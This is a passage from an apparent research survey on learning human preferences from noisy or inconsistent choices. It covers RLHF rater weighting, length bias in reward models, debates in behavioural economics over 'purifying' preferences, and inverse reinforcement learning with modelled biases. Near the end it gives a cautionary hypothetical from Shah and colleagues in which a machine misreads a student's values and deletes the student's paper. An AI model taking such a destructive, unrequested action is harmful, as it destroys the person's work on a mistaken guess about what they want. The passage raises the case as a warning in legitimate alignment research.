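Some researchers correct the ratings instead of changing the form of the reward. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) gives each rater a trust value, which multiplies the difference in rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. During training, trust rises for raters who agree with the current reward function and moves toward zero for those whose answers seem unrelated to it. It becomes negative for raters who consistently disagree, and the method then treats their choices as evidence that the option they rejected is better.

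Suppose 60% of raters like long answers, 40% like short ones, and everyone picks what they like 90% of the time. With ordinary pooling, 58% of choices favor the long answer, so its score is 0.32 higher than the short answer's. With trust values of 1 for the majority and −1 for the minority, the gap grows to 2.2, because the reward for long answers goes up each time someone in the minority chooses a short one.

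If the reward function and every trust value are reversed, they fit the ratings equally well, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's negated pairs fit the same behavior. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most raters are reliable. In simulations where this was true, the method found the right direction for the reward function about 99% of the time. It also learned better policies than earlier methods on four simulated control tasks when a minority of raters gave reversed answers.

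In these experiments, the "true" preference is a single reward function that everyone is assumed to share, so anyone who consistently disagrees is wrong by definition. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge whether a robot has done an assigned task, because someone who keeps preferring failed attempts has probably misread the instructions. It is harder to justify for questions of tone, politics or level of detail.

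Hosseini and colleagues also describe two recent methods for language models. RE-PO estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each rating is to be correct, then gives less weight to doubtful ratings. RGPO estimates a consensus and gives more weight to ratings that agree with it. Either method could discount ratings that reflect a minority's values as if they were careless. Saravanan and colleagues' repeated questions would provide a partial check, since careless raters tend to contradict themselves, unlike people who hold different values.

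*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a less drastic approach that gives each rater their own β. This approach still assumes that everyone would rank the answers in the same order if they chose carefully. Other researchers train a separate reward model for each person or group, but according to the review, it is an open question when sparse and conflicting comparisons are enough to identify such a model.

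### Removing a taste for length and style

Across public datasets, raters choose the longer answer 56–63% of the time. They may enjoy detail, longer answers may contain more of what they need, or they may judge by length when they don't want to check the content. Researchers who remove the effect of length from a reward model assume that length mostly isn't something people value.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) removed length and formatting bias from a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They tested it on RM-Bench, a set of questions that each have one correct and one incorrect answer, with each answer written in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer is more elaborate in the Easy part, the two answers have the same style in the Normal part, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in the Hard part.

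The researchers estimated how each training pair affected the model's performance on each part. They then reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on Easy and better on Hard, and retrained it. A second version set separate targets for five subject areas.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
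| Reweighted by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

With the simpler weights, accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard and fell by 14.0 on Easy because the model relied less on style. The model didn't get better at judging content, since accuracy also fell slightly on Normal, where style can't help.

The "true" preference here is the benchmark's label, which stays the same when a language model rewrites an answer in another style. This makes sense for mathematics and code, since formatting can't make a wrong answer right. But the benchmark doesn't measure whether people prefer one correct answer to another because it is clearer or more detailed, so it can't show whether the correction removed a preference people really have.

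Some training methods divide differences in reward by a fitted scale, which researchers might interpret as the amount of noise in the ratings. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found that variation in the length of answers can change this scale even when the strength of people's preferences stays the same.

Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, make the opposite correction. They train on many labels from a language model and a few from people, and treat the human labels as the truth. Language models that judge answers often favor long or flattering ones, so the method uses the human labels to correct them. At each training step, it leaves a fraction 1 − a of the language model's bias uncorrected. With plenty of machine labels, the best choice is

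a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the bias, n is the number of human labels in the step, and S is the variation in the human labels' effect on training that the machine labels don't account for. If B² is 0.01 and S is 1, then 100 human labels give a = 0.5, so half the bias remains, and 900 give a = 0.9. Leaving some bias in place can be better than relying on a few noisy human labels. But if people themselves choose long answers, for whatever reason, this method counts that as part of the truth, while the RM-Bench correction tries to remove it.

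Written explanations could help separate these cases, because a rater might say that an answer was better for including a missing cause, or just that it looked thorough. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people's written criticisms with those of reward models that explain their choices. When leading models picked the same answer as people, the models' reasons were flawed 20–30% of the time. In one example, a person rejected a message to a friend who had lost his job, saying that it dismissed the friend's feelings, while a model praised its "upbeat energy".

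This study counted a judgment as correct only if it matched both the human choice and the main points of the human explanation. Training on choices and explanations worked better than training on choices alone. As with Alice's account of her poker hand, researchers still have to assume that the explanations are honest and accurate.

### When a single score is good enough

Many rating errors are plain mistakes. A rater may prefer a wrong proof because they missed a faulty step, not because they have unusual values, and would want a reward model to average out such errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the hidden influences on each answer's value are independent and follow the same distribution, then under mild conditions the reward model ranks answers by their average value, so ordinary pooling works given enough data. Their theorem doesn't cover errors that affect some kinds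 of answer more than others, such as a habit of overrating confident ones.

A company that needs one default answer for everyone has to combine people's preferences. One method, Borda count, often favors an answer that few people strongly dislike, which can be a sensible compromise.

In another experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues found that a single model can predict the choices of a divided population fairly well. They simulated raters from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. A model trained on all the raters predicted between 68% and 75% of choices correctly, depending on the country. Models trained on each country separately did at most 2.5 points better, and the one for Mexico did slightly worse than the shared model.

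But a model can predict well on average and still do poorly for some people. *Beyond the Binary* found that reward models matched people's judgments less well on the kinds of question where raters disagreed. In the polling experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues also measured how much reward each country lost compared with a model built for it. With the single model, Mexico lost the most, 3.18. When they trained one model to limit the largest loss, Mexico's loss fell to 1.73 and the other three countries lost nothing. They needed to know which answers came from the same rater to do this, with 32 questions for each rater. Most pooled datasets don't contain that much information about anyone.

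## Who decides which choices count as mistakes?

A researcher who corrects ratings for length, or gives less weight to ratings that look biased, has to decide which choices were mistakes. Economists have argued about the same decision since the early 2000s, when some began to recommend policies that steer people toward better choices.

Economists usually judge a policy by whether people get what they prefer, and they infer people's preferences from their choices. This only works if the choices are consistent with each other. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes several experiments in which people's choices are inconsistent.

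In one experiment, students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Other students received the mug first, then said whether they would sell it for each of the same sums. Both groups could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 in the first group and $7.12 in the second. A likely reason is that losing something affects people more than gaining it. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

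In another experiment, workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Again, the time of the choice seems irrelevant, but the results don't show whether the apple or the chocolate bar was the right choice.

Some mistakes are easy to identify. In some energy markets, competing companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. The tariffs can be ranked by price, without relying on the customer's judgment, but there is no similar way to rank an apple against a chocolate bar. Asking people how happy they are doesn't solve this problem, because the weight they give to each part of their lives depends on what they happen to be thinking about.

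### Removing the errors

Many economists respond with preference purification, which means reconstructing the preferences a person would have shown without reasoning errors. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote the book *Nudge*, use the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The cafeteria's director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make customers better off "as judged by themselves", meaning judged by what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

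Other economists purify preferences with equations. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker imagine a physician who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical medical gambles, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory, in which the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The physician fits a more flexible model to the answers, one that allows for distorted probabilities and extra weight on losses. She then removes both distortions and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

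A famous puzzle called the Allais paradox shows what this correction assumes. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a value of 0, then in expected utility theory the first preference means that

0.11 × value of $500,000 > 0.10 × value of $2.5 million,

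and the second means exactly the opposite.

The flexible model explains the pair of choices by assuming that people give more weight to the step from 99% to 100% than to the step from 10% to 11%. Purification treats this extra weight as an error. Infante and colleagues ask what the error is supposed to be, since people in these experiments know the probabilities and could repeat them correctly. The participants choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but that doesn't mean they have any.

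### Would a perfect reasoner ignore the display?

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The agent has complete and stable preferences, but the shell interferes with acting on them through inattention, poor calculation or weak will. They test this idea with a customer called Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is more prominent, and would pay slightly extra for it.

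The director wants to know what Joe would choose if he made no reasoning errors. SuperReasoner is an imaginary person who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows precisely how fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he concluded that fruit was better overall, he would have the self-control to take it.

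But his reasoning may not settle the matter. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be a single correct way to do this. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, so he is still drawn to whatever is at the front. If there is no single correct way to weigh the two, he can act on that feeling without breaking any principle of good reasoning. His choice can then depend on the display, as Joe's does, so it doesn't tell the director where to put the cake.

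Someone could reply that a fully rational person must have a settled preference between any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. The director couldn't know which preference he would invent, and it wouldn't be one Joe already had.

Infante and colleagues object to describing corrected preferences as what a person really wanted, but they don't object to every use of them. An economist who models unemployment by location may have to assign one address to a person with two homes, without claiming to have found their true home. Similarly, a physician could force a patient's answers into a consistent model because she needs one to make a decision.

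### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) questions the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. (An "Econ" is Thaler and Sunstein's name for the perfectly rational person of economics textbooks.) He gives the example of Joe, who generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do. We can conclude that Joe would be better off with fruit without imagining an Econ inside him who has already weighed everything up.

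*'On the Econ within'*, a reply by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), adds details to the story. Joe cares about health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people shouldn't always be bound by their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had gone to the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the cheaper fruit. Asking Joe which of these moods represents his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on when we ask.

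Hausman also suggests studying people's preferences in experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that often nobody knows which method is unbiased. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two options, or ask how much money each option is worth to them. Both methods seem fair, but for some pairs of options they produce systematically different rankings.

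The strength of Hausman's argument seems to depend on the person. If Joe regretted choosing the cake in every mood, even while standing at the counter, it would be reasonable to call the choice a mistake. The case is harder if Joe changes his mind with his surroundings, and purification was meant to help people like that.

### Coherence without an inner agent

A later defense of purification relies on structural rationality, which means that a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however the person came to have them. On this view, Joe's purified preferences are the ones he would have if all his attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to his present ones. This defense doesn't require an inner agent who already has these preferences.

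Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit over cake, and knows the choice is up to him, but intends to take the cake. He could become coherent either by changing his mind about the cake or by giving up on staying healthy. Each option changes one intention, so it isn't obvious that either is closer to the real Joe.

In this defense, common knowledge about what is usually good for people, such as health, breaks such ties. This is legitimate if preferences are only evidence of a person's welfare, as Hausman believes, because other evidence can then count too. If Joe had a coherent preference for cake, it could still outweigh the general rule about health. But when there is a tie, a general opinion about health decides the matter instead of Joe's own attitudes.

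To show how common such ties could be, Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone who compares three flats and always prefers the one that is better on two of the three features.

| Flat | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | Close |
| Medium | Short | Far away |
| Large | Long | Medium distance |

The medium flat beats the small one on size and commute, the large flat beats the medium one on size and nature, and the small flat beats the large one on commute and nature. The renter's preferences run in a circle. Reversing any one of them removes the circle, but each reversal puts a different flat at the top. For example, if the renter decides the small flat is better than the medium one, the small flat ranks first.

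Thoma accepts, for the sake of argument, that rational people must have consistent preferences. The fallacy is to conclude from this that economists can measure a person's welfare precisely. Rationality may require the renter to settle on a ranking of the flats, but not any particular ranking. Until the renter settles on one, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them.

The inner-agent objection remains disputed. Some theories define welfare as getting what one would want if well informed, and Fumagalli (2025) defends them against the objection in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*.

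### Why a fixed ranking conflicts with consumer sovereignty

The working paper *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents the difficulty as an impossibility result. It uses four axioms, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026) discuss in detail in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*. In these axioms, a "context" is anything that affects a person's choice but that the analyst considers irrelevant to their welfare, such as the position of the cake.

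- **Normative individualism:** an option can be better for a person only if they would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
- **Context-independent choice:** the person makes the same choice in every context.
- **Normative context-independence:** what is better for the person is the same in every context.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** in each context, whatever the person chooses is better for them.

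If Joe takes fruit wherever it is placed, normative individualism implies that fruit is better for him in every context. This gives him a fixed ranking that matches his choices, so there is no conflict. Traditional welfare economics implicitly assumes that everyone chooses this consistently.

But if Joe takes whichever food is at the front, consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him when cake is in front and fruit is better when fruit is in front. This violates normative context-independence, which requires a fixed ranking of the two foods across displays. Normative individualism can't determine which food should rank higher, because Joe chooses each one in at least one display. The analyst therefore has to give up either consumer sovereignty or the fixed ranking.

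This conflict follows almost immediately from the definitions. The working paper's broader, more cautious conclusion is that there might be no general way to infer true preferences from incoherent choices, which still allows for easy cases like the energy tariffs.

Purification keeps the fixed ranking and gives up consumer sovereignty. Sugden, one of Joe's inventors, instead keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up the fixed ranking. He proposes judging policies by whether they give people more options, whatever they then choose. This doesn't require anyone to identify mistakes, but Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object that it offers little to someone who wants to overcome an addiction, or whose choices depend on marketing tricks they don't know about.

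### Ranking only what never conflicts

In 2009, Bernheim and Rangel published a framework that keeps both principles for some choices. They count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices conflict, the analyst leaves the options unranked and has "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

Suppose the cafeteria also sells a stale roll, and Joe chooses between two foods at a time.

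| Display | Cake or fruit | Cake or roll | Fruit or roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake at the front | Cake | Cake | Fruit |
| Fruit at the front | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |

Joe never chooses the stale roll over cake or fruit, so both are better for him than the roll. The director therefore knows not to replace either with stale rolls, but cake and fruit remain unranked, so she still doesn't know which to put at the front.

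The rule is also very strict. If Joe took fruit in 99 contexts and cake in one, the two would still be unranked. Once the analyst has seen Joe choose between each pair of options, studying more contexts can only remove rankings. The framework therefore ranks fewer options when framing affects more of Joe's choices.

To get more rankings, Bernheim and Rangel suggest discarding choices from "suspect" situations, in which something impairs the person's ability to pay attention, process information or do what they intend. Suppose one analyst thinks a prominent cake weakens Joe's self-control, so she discards the first row of the table and concludes that fruit is better. A second analyst thinks a prominent bowl of fruit distracts Joe from food he would enjoy more, so this analyst discards the second row and concludes that cake is better. Both apply the same rule to the same record, and their rankings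 differ only because they disagree about which display is suspect.

In 2016 Bernheim proposed a narrower test. A choice is a mistake if the person had the correct information but misunderstood the options, and would otherwise have chosen differently. If Joe takes the cake because he misread the label and thinks it is sugar-free, and he would otherwise have taken fruit, his choice is a mistake. A tourist in Britain who looks the wrong way before crossing the road also makes a clear mistake. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev find it much harder to say whether the test covers someone who knows the risks of sugar or alcohol and has some anyway.

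### Can an economist correct mistakes without being paternalistic?

Economists who purify preferences usually say that they respect people's own views of what is good for them. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) argues that this puts them in a dilemma.

If purified preferences already exist in people's minds, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their own better judgment. This may be true of some people who binge, but it isn't plausible for everyone who gives the usual answers to the Allais paradox. If purified preferences are instead what people would want under better conditions, they may have little to do with what people want now. Someone who already knew everything might have no wish to read, but that is no reason to take books away from people who want to learn.

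Thoma proposes starting from people's more basic desires, such as for health, taste and low cost. People form a preference between cake and fruit by weighing these desires, often only when they have to choose. An economist can then call a choice mistaken if it serves the person's own desires badly. When choices conflict and nothing suggests a misunderstanding, each may be an acceptable way of weighing desires that were never precise.

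This gives Bernheim and Rangel's rule a justification that doesn't depend on an inner agent. If Joe never chooses the stale roll, his desires probably favor the other foods however he weighs those desires. If he switches between cake and fruit, his desires may not be precise enough to rank them. Leaving the two unranked then describes Joe accurately, and learning more about the same desires wouldn't necessarily change that.

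Thoma acknowledges that even this approach is somewhat paternalistic, because it lets an adviser overrule people about how to get what they want. If we should respect people's judgment about their goals even when it is wrong, it isn't clear why we shouldn't also respect their mistaken judgment about how to reach those goals.

### How the analyst's values enter

In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma argues that when people's desires don't determine a ranking, analysts tend to fill the gap with their own values. Writers on nudging often assume that people really prefer the healthier food. The equations that Bleichrodt and colleagues use to correct risky choices favor risk neutrality.

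In the Allais paradox, people usually take the safer option in one choice and the riskier option in the other, which is inconsistent. They can become consistent by taking the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. The statistician Leonard Savage first gave the usual answers, then reconsidered and took the safer option both times. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his revision, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct one. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which solution reflects a person's real attitude to risk. An analyst who chooses a solution for someone may correct a choice that wasn't against that person's interests.

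Thoma sees two honest approaches for economists. They can accept that some options have no ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or they can openly use other values, such as health, to rank those options, as long as the public has democratic control over the choice of values. With the second approach, they would no longer be measuring only what people want.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev likewise ask economists to state which values they rely on. They compare both purification and Bernheim and Rangel's framework with other approaches that also depend on the analyst's judgment. For example, Harrison and Ross estimate people's attitudes to risk from simple choices in a laboratory and use the estimates to judge their insurance decisions. This assumes that irrelevant influences affect the laboratory choices less than the insurance decisions. Kahneman once proposed adding up people's pleasure and pain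 from moment to moment, but this gives no priority to how they remember their lives, which may matter more to them.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's own proposal, consumer autonomy, is a weaker form of consumer sovereignty. Under it, an analyst should treat a choice as showing what is better for someone only if the person knows about the irrelevant influences on that choice. If Joe doesn't realize that the display affects him, the director should tell him instead of guessing what he would otherwise want. Knowing isn't always enough, since people with addictions may understand what is influencing them and still be unable to resist it. The analyst also still decides which influences are irrelevant.

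*Do I contradict myself?*, a post on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, similarly argues that knowing a person's behavior and preferences isn't enough to tell whether they are inconsistent. The author's favorite movie depends on their mood. They would like more control over their moods, and might get rid of some very negative ones, but they don't want their moods to stop changing. A system that treated the changes in favorite movie as errors would remove something the author wants to keep. The post therefore calls for a formal account of preferences that includes meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Joe is a difficult case for this proposal too, because what he wants to want may be different at the mirror and at the counter.

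## Do models of specific biases, or models learned from data, recover values better?

A researcher who has decided which choices are mistakes still has to infer the values behind them. The researcher can write specific biases into the behavioral model by hand, or train a model to learn them from people's behavior. Both approaches drop the assumption that people are noisily optimal, but each requires a new assumption.

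### Temptation and false beliefs

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a learner that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It allows for people who discount hyperbolically and so make plans they later abandon. Unlike a naive planner, a sophisticated one expects this and plans around it.

Suppose a diner is walking to a vegetarian café five steps away and will pass a donut shop after three. Donuts are worth 4 on arrival and −3 a step later, when the regret sets in. The café's food is worth 1 on arrival and 3 a step later. A detour that avoids the donut shop adds two steps. If the diner divides each reward by 1 plus its delay in steps, the discounted values are:

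| Where the diner is | Donuts | Café by the short route | Café by the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| At the donut shop | 2.50 | 1.08 | – |

A naive diner takes the short route to the café, is tempted on the way and eats donuts instead, while a sophisticated diner foresees the temptation and takes the detour. In Evans and colleagues' version, an identical donut shop is closer to the start, so someone who only wanted donuts would have gone there. Their learner can therefore infer from the naive diner's path that the diner probably values the café more than donuts, but not by enough to resist temptation.

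The learner isn't given the person's type, so it considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise and type of planner, and calculates how well each explains the path. A diner who takes a detour past a closed noodle shop, for example, may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

In one test, a diner ate donuts on two trips and went to the café on a third. A learner that modeled hyperbolic discounting gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café. A learner without this bias in its model inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

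Evans and colleagues compared such inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the diner preferred the café. This is close to the learner's figure, but the sample is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen the diner choose the café twice rated temptation as the best explanation for the later trips. People without this background more often suggested false beliefs or a simple preference. The learner also ranked temptation, false beliefs and a simple preference as the top three explanations.

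This approach models people's mistakes as the result of specific biases instead of random error, and assumes that its list of biases includes the ones that matter. The comparison with human judges also assumes that people are good at inferring each other's values.

### When a known bias helps

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's biases can make their values easier to infer, as long as the learner knows what those biases are.

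The researchers started from the equation for optimal planning and changed one part at a time. Changing the probabilities produced simulated people who were too optimistic or overestimated their control over events. Changing the discounting produced short-sighted people, and changing the rewards produced people who cared more about losses than gains (loss aversion). A learner with the correct model then inferred each person's rewards from up to 30 steps of behavior. Every bias except loss aversion led, at some strength, to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

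A learner can sometimes infer more about what a person wants from biased behavior, because that behavior can vary more with what the person wants. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. The learner began with four equally likely reward functions. It typically still gave the true one a probability of 25% after watching the far-sighted drivers, but 50% after watching the short-sighted ones.

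When the learner wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, its inferences could be worse than its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a large one in the distance. A Boltzmann learner infers that the distant reward can't be much larger. If it started with even odds that the distant reward was much larger and is now 99% sure that it isn't, its estimate is worse than if it had ignored the behavior.

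An imperfect model of a bias can still help. In many cases, a learner given the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that modeled people as short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it.

All the people in this study were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that to run the same test on real people, researchers would first have to know what those people want. If they worked that out using a wrong assumption about biases, the test wouldn't reveal the mistake.

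### Limited attention

Several newer models draw on psychological research into why people fall short of optimal behavior. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modeled drivers who can't pay attention to everything. Each simulated driver plans with a simplified picture of the road. Including more objects in the picture can lead to better driving but takes more effort. Drivers also have habits of noticing or ignoring certain things. A driver with a moderate habit of ignoring ice drove over the first of two icy patches but avoided the second, while a driver with a stronger habit drove over both and risked sliding into parked cars.

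The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 trips. They estimated habits involving ice and traffic cones well, but habits involving parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers tended to pay attention to parked cars whatever their habits.

They also tested whether ordinary IRL could explain a driver who ignored ice. It could add a reward for driving on ice and adjust the amount of noise and the discount factor, but the best-fitting driver still behaved more randomly than the original and sometimes failed to reach the goal. The original driver used two icy patches about equally often, while the fitted one used only the first. Unlike in the cake example, the researcher would be able to tell from the poor fit that something was wrong.

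This method no longer assumes that people notice everything, but it assumes that the researcher knows what those people want. It therefore recovers biases rather than values, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring both together for future work. They also tested the method in traffic scenes recorded on real roads, though still with simulated drivers, and found that 12 minutes of driving was enough to estimate a driver's habits.

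### Varying foresight

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied real people playing two games, one in which 52 people crossed a busy street and one in which 47 people overtook cars on a highway. Standard IRL assumes that people consider the whole future. Kim and colleagues instead trained several policies that share a reward function but add up its rewards over different numbers of steps and use a learned estimate for everything later. Another network sets how much weight each policy gets in each situation. In the street game, for example, policies that added up rewards over fewer steps got more weight when a car was near.

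| Model | Actions predicted correctly, street | Actions predicted correctly, highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mix of foresight, fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mix of foresight, varying with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying foresight clearly improved the predictions, although plain imitation still did best. But the new model hardly changed the inferred values. Its rewards correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the street game and 0.86 in the highway game. When the researchers trained the same method twice, the two sets of rewards correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 in the street game and 0.83 to 0.88 in the highway game. Changing the behavioral model therefore made little more difference than repeating the training. The study can't show which rewards are closer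 to what the players wanted, because nobody knows their true values.

This approach replaces unlimited foresight with a short list of planning depths, and assumes that people want the same things at every depth. Kim and colleagues note that Google Maps researchers, working at a much larger scale, predicted routes at least as well with a ten-step horizon as with an unlimited one.

### People who are still learning

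Someone who has just joined a streaming service may watch several genres before finding out that they like thrillers. A system that treats all these choices as evidence of what they like will infer tastes they don't have. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes that people improve with experience while their values stay the same, instead of assuming that they are competent from the start.

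The paper proves different results for two kinds of improvement. In the first, a diner's average loss, compared with always ordering the best dish, shrinks toward zero. A machine can then do almost as well as the diner by copying their most recent order. But this kind of improvement isn't enough for the machine to learn how much the diner likes each dish. For any method of inferring these values, there is a possible diner for whom the average error never disappears.

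Suppose instead that the diner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational. They keep making mistakes, and the frequency of each mistake shows how much worse that dish is. For example, a diner who values cake at 1 more than salad might choose at random for ten lunches and then take cake 73% of the time. If the learner is given the correct β of 1, its estimate of the gap will typically be about 0.89 after 100 lunches and 0.99 after 1,000. It can learn more about this diner because it is built on stronger assumptions about how they make mistakes.

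### Telling people what to want

Researchers can partly test a hand-built model on real people by giving those people a goal. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Yoon and colleagues told people to be informative, kind or both, and asked how they would comment on someone's work, such as a cake. People trying to be both might call a terrible cake "not amazing". A learner that assumes speakers only want to inform would conclude that the cake was mediocre.

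Yoon and colleagues' model gives separate weights to being informative, being kind and making a certain impression. When they fitted it to people's answers, the weights for informing and kindness varied with the goals people had been instructed to pursue. This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because the researchers knew something about what each person was trying to do. But the model still assumes that these three goals cover what matters in such conversations.

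### A value function from money gambles

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed prospect theory to explain choices between gambles. In this theory, unlike in expected utility theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, such as their current wealth. Each extra dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before, and losses matter more than equal gains. In Chan and colleagues' simplified version, a gain of r is worth ln(1 + r), and a loss of r is worth −c × ln(1 + r). With c = 2, winning $100 is worth 4.6 and losing $100 is worth −9.2.

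*KTO* (2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, which adapts this idea to train language models. It learns from answers that people have labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need comparisons between pairs. As *MR-Align* (2025) explains, the method defines the reward for an answer as

ln(probability of the answer under the current model / its probability under the original model).

If training has made an answer twice as likely, its reward is therefore 0.69. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) describes the reference point as a measure of how far the model's answers have moved, on average, from the original model's. KTO subtracts this reference point from the reward and puts the result through an S-shaped curve. Training is then meant to move the rewards of good answers above the reference point and those of bad answers below it.

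The curve is almost flat far from the reference point, so an answer with a surprising label has little influence on training. This may be one reason the method works well despite wrong labels.

In *KTO*'s experiments, the method did as well as or better than methods that use comparisons. The paper suggests that such training objectives work partly because they reflect human biases. But these results don't show that people judge text as they judge gambles. Someone who loses $100 knows it, whereas someone reading an answer doesn't know how training changed its probability. The S-shaped curve might work well just because it limits the influence of unusual examples. *KTO* also concludes that no single training objective is best in every setting.

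KTO and preference purification use prospect theory for opposite purposes. The physician in Bleichrodt and colleagues' example estimated her patient's distortions so that she could remove them, whereas KTO includes similar distortions in the value it trains the model to maximize. Including them makes sense if losses really are worse for people than equal gains are good. If people merely overreact to losses, KTO trains the model to optimize for a bias. KTO replaces the Bradley–Terry assumption about how people compare two answers with an assumption about how they value a single answer, but leaves open whether that valuation contains mistakes.

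### Learning the planner

Researchers who don't know which biases people have could try to learn the whole behavioral model from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) explores this approach as a way to avoid the harm that a wrong guess about biases can do. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A learner that only models impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. A machine that acted on this inference could delete the paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

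Shah and colleagues represented the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces a policy. The network is differentiable, so researchers can calculate how a small change in the rewards, or in the network itself, would affect the policy. This lets them train the network on tasks with known rewards, then keep it fixed and adjust the rewards for a new task until the network's policy matches what the person did.

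Any reward function can fit any behavior if the planner is unrestricted, so the researchers needed further assumptions. They assumed that each demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways to rule out absurd planners.

- **Some rewards are known.** The learner knew the rewards for 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations and used these to train the planner.
- **The demonstrator is nearly optimal.** The learner knew none of the rewards. It first trained the planner to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

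The researchers simulated 12 demonstrators in small mazes. One was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive, one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident about this. The other six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a machine earned by acting on the inferred rewards. The last column shows how well each method predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

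| Planner | Reward earned, all demonstrators | Reward earned, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation, assumes optimality | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network, assumes optimality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
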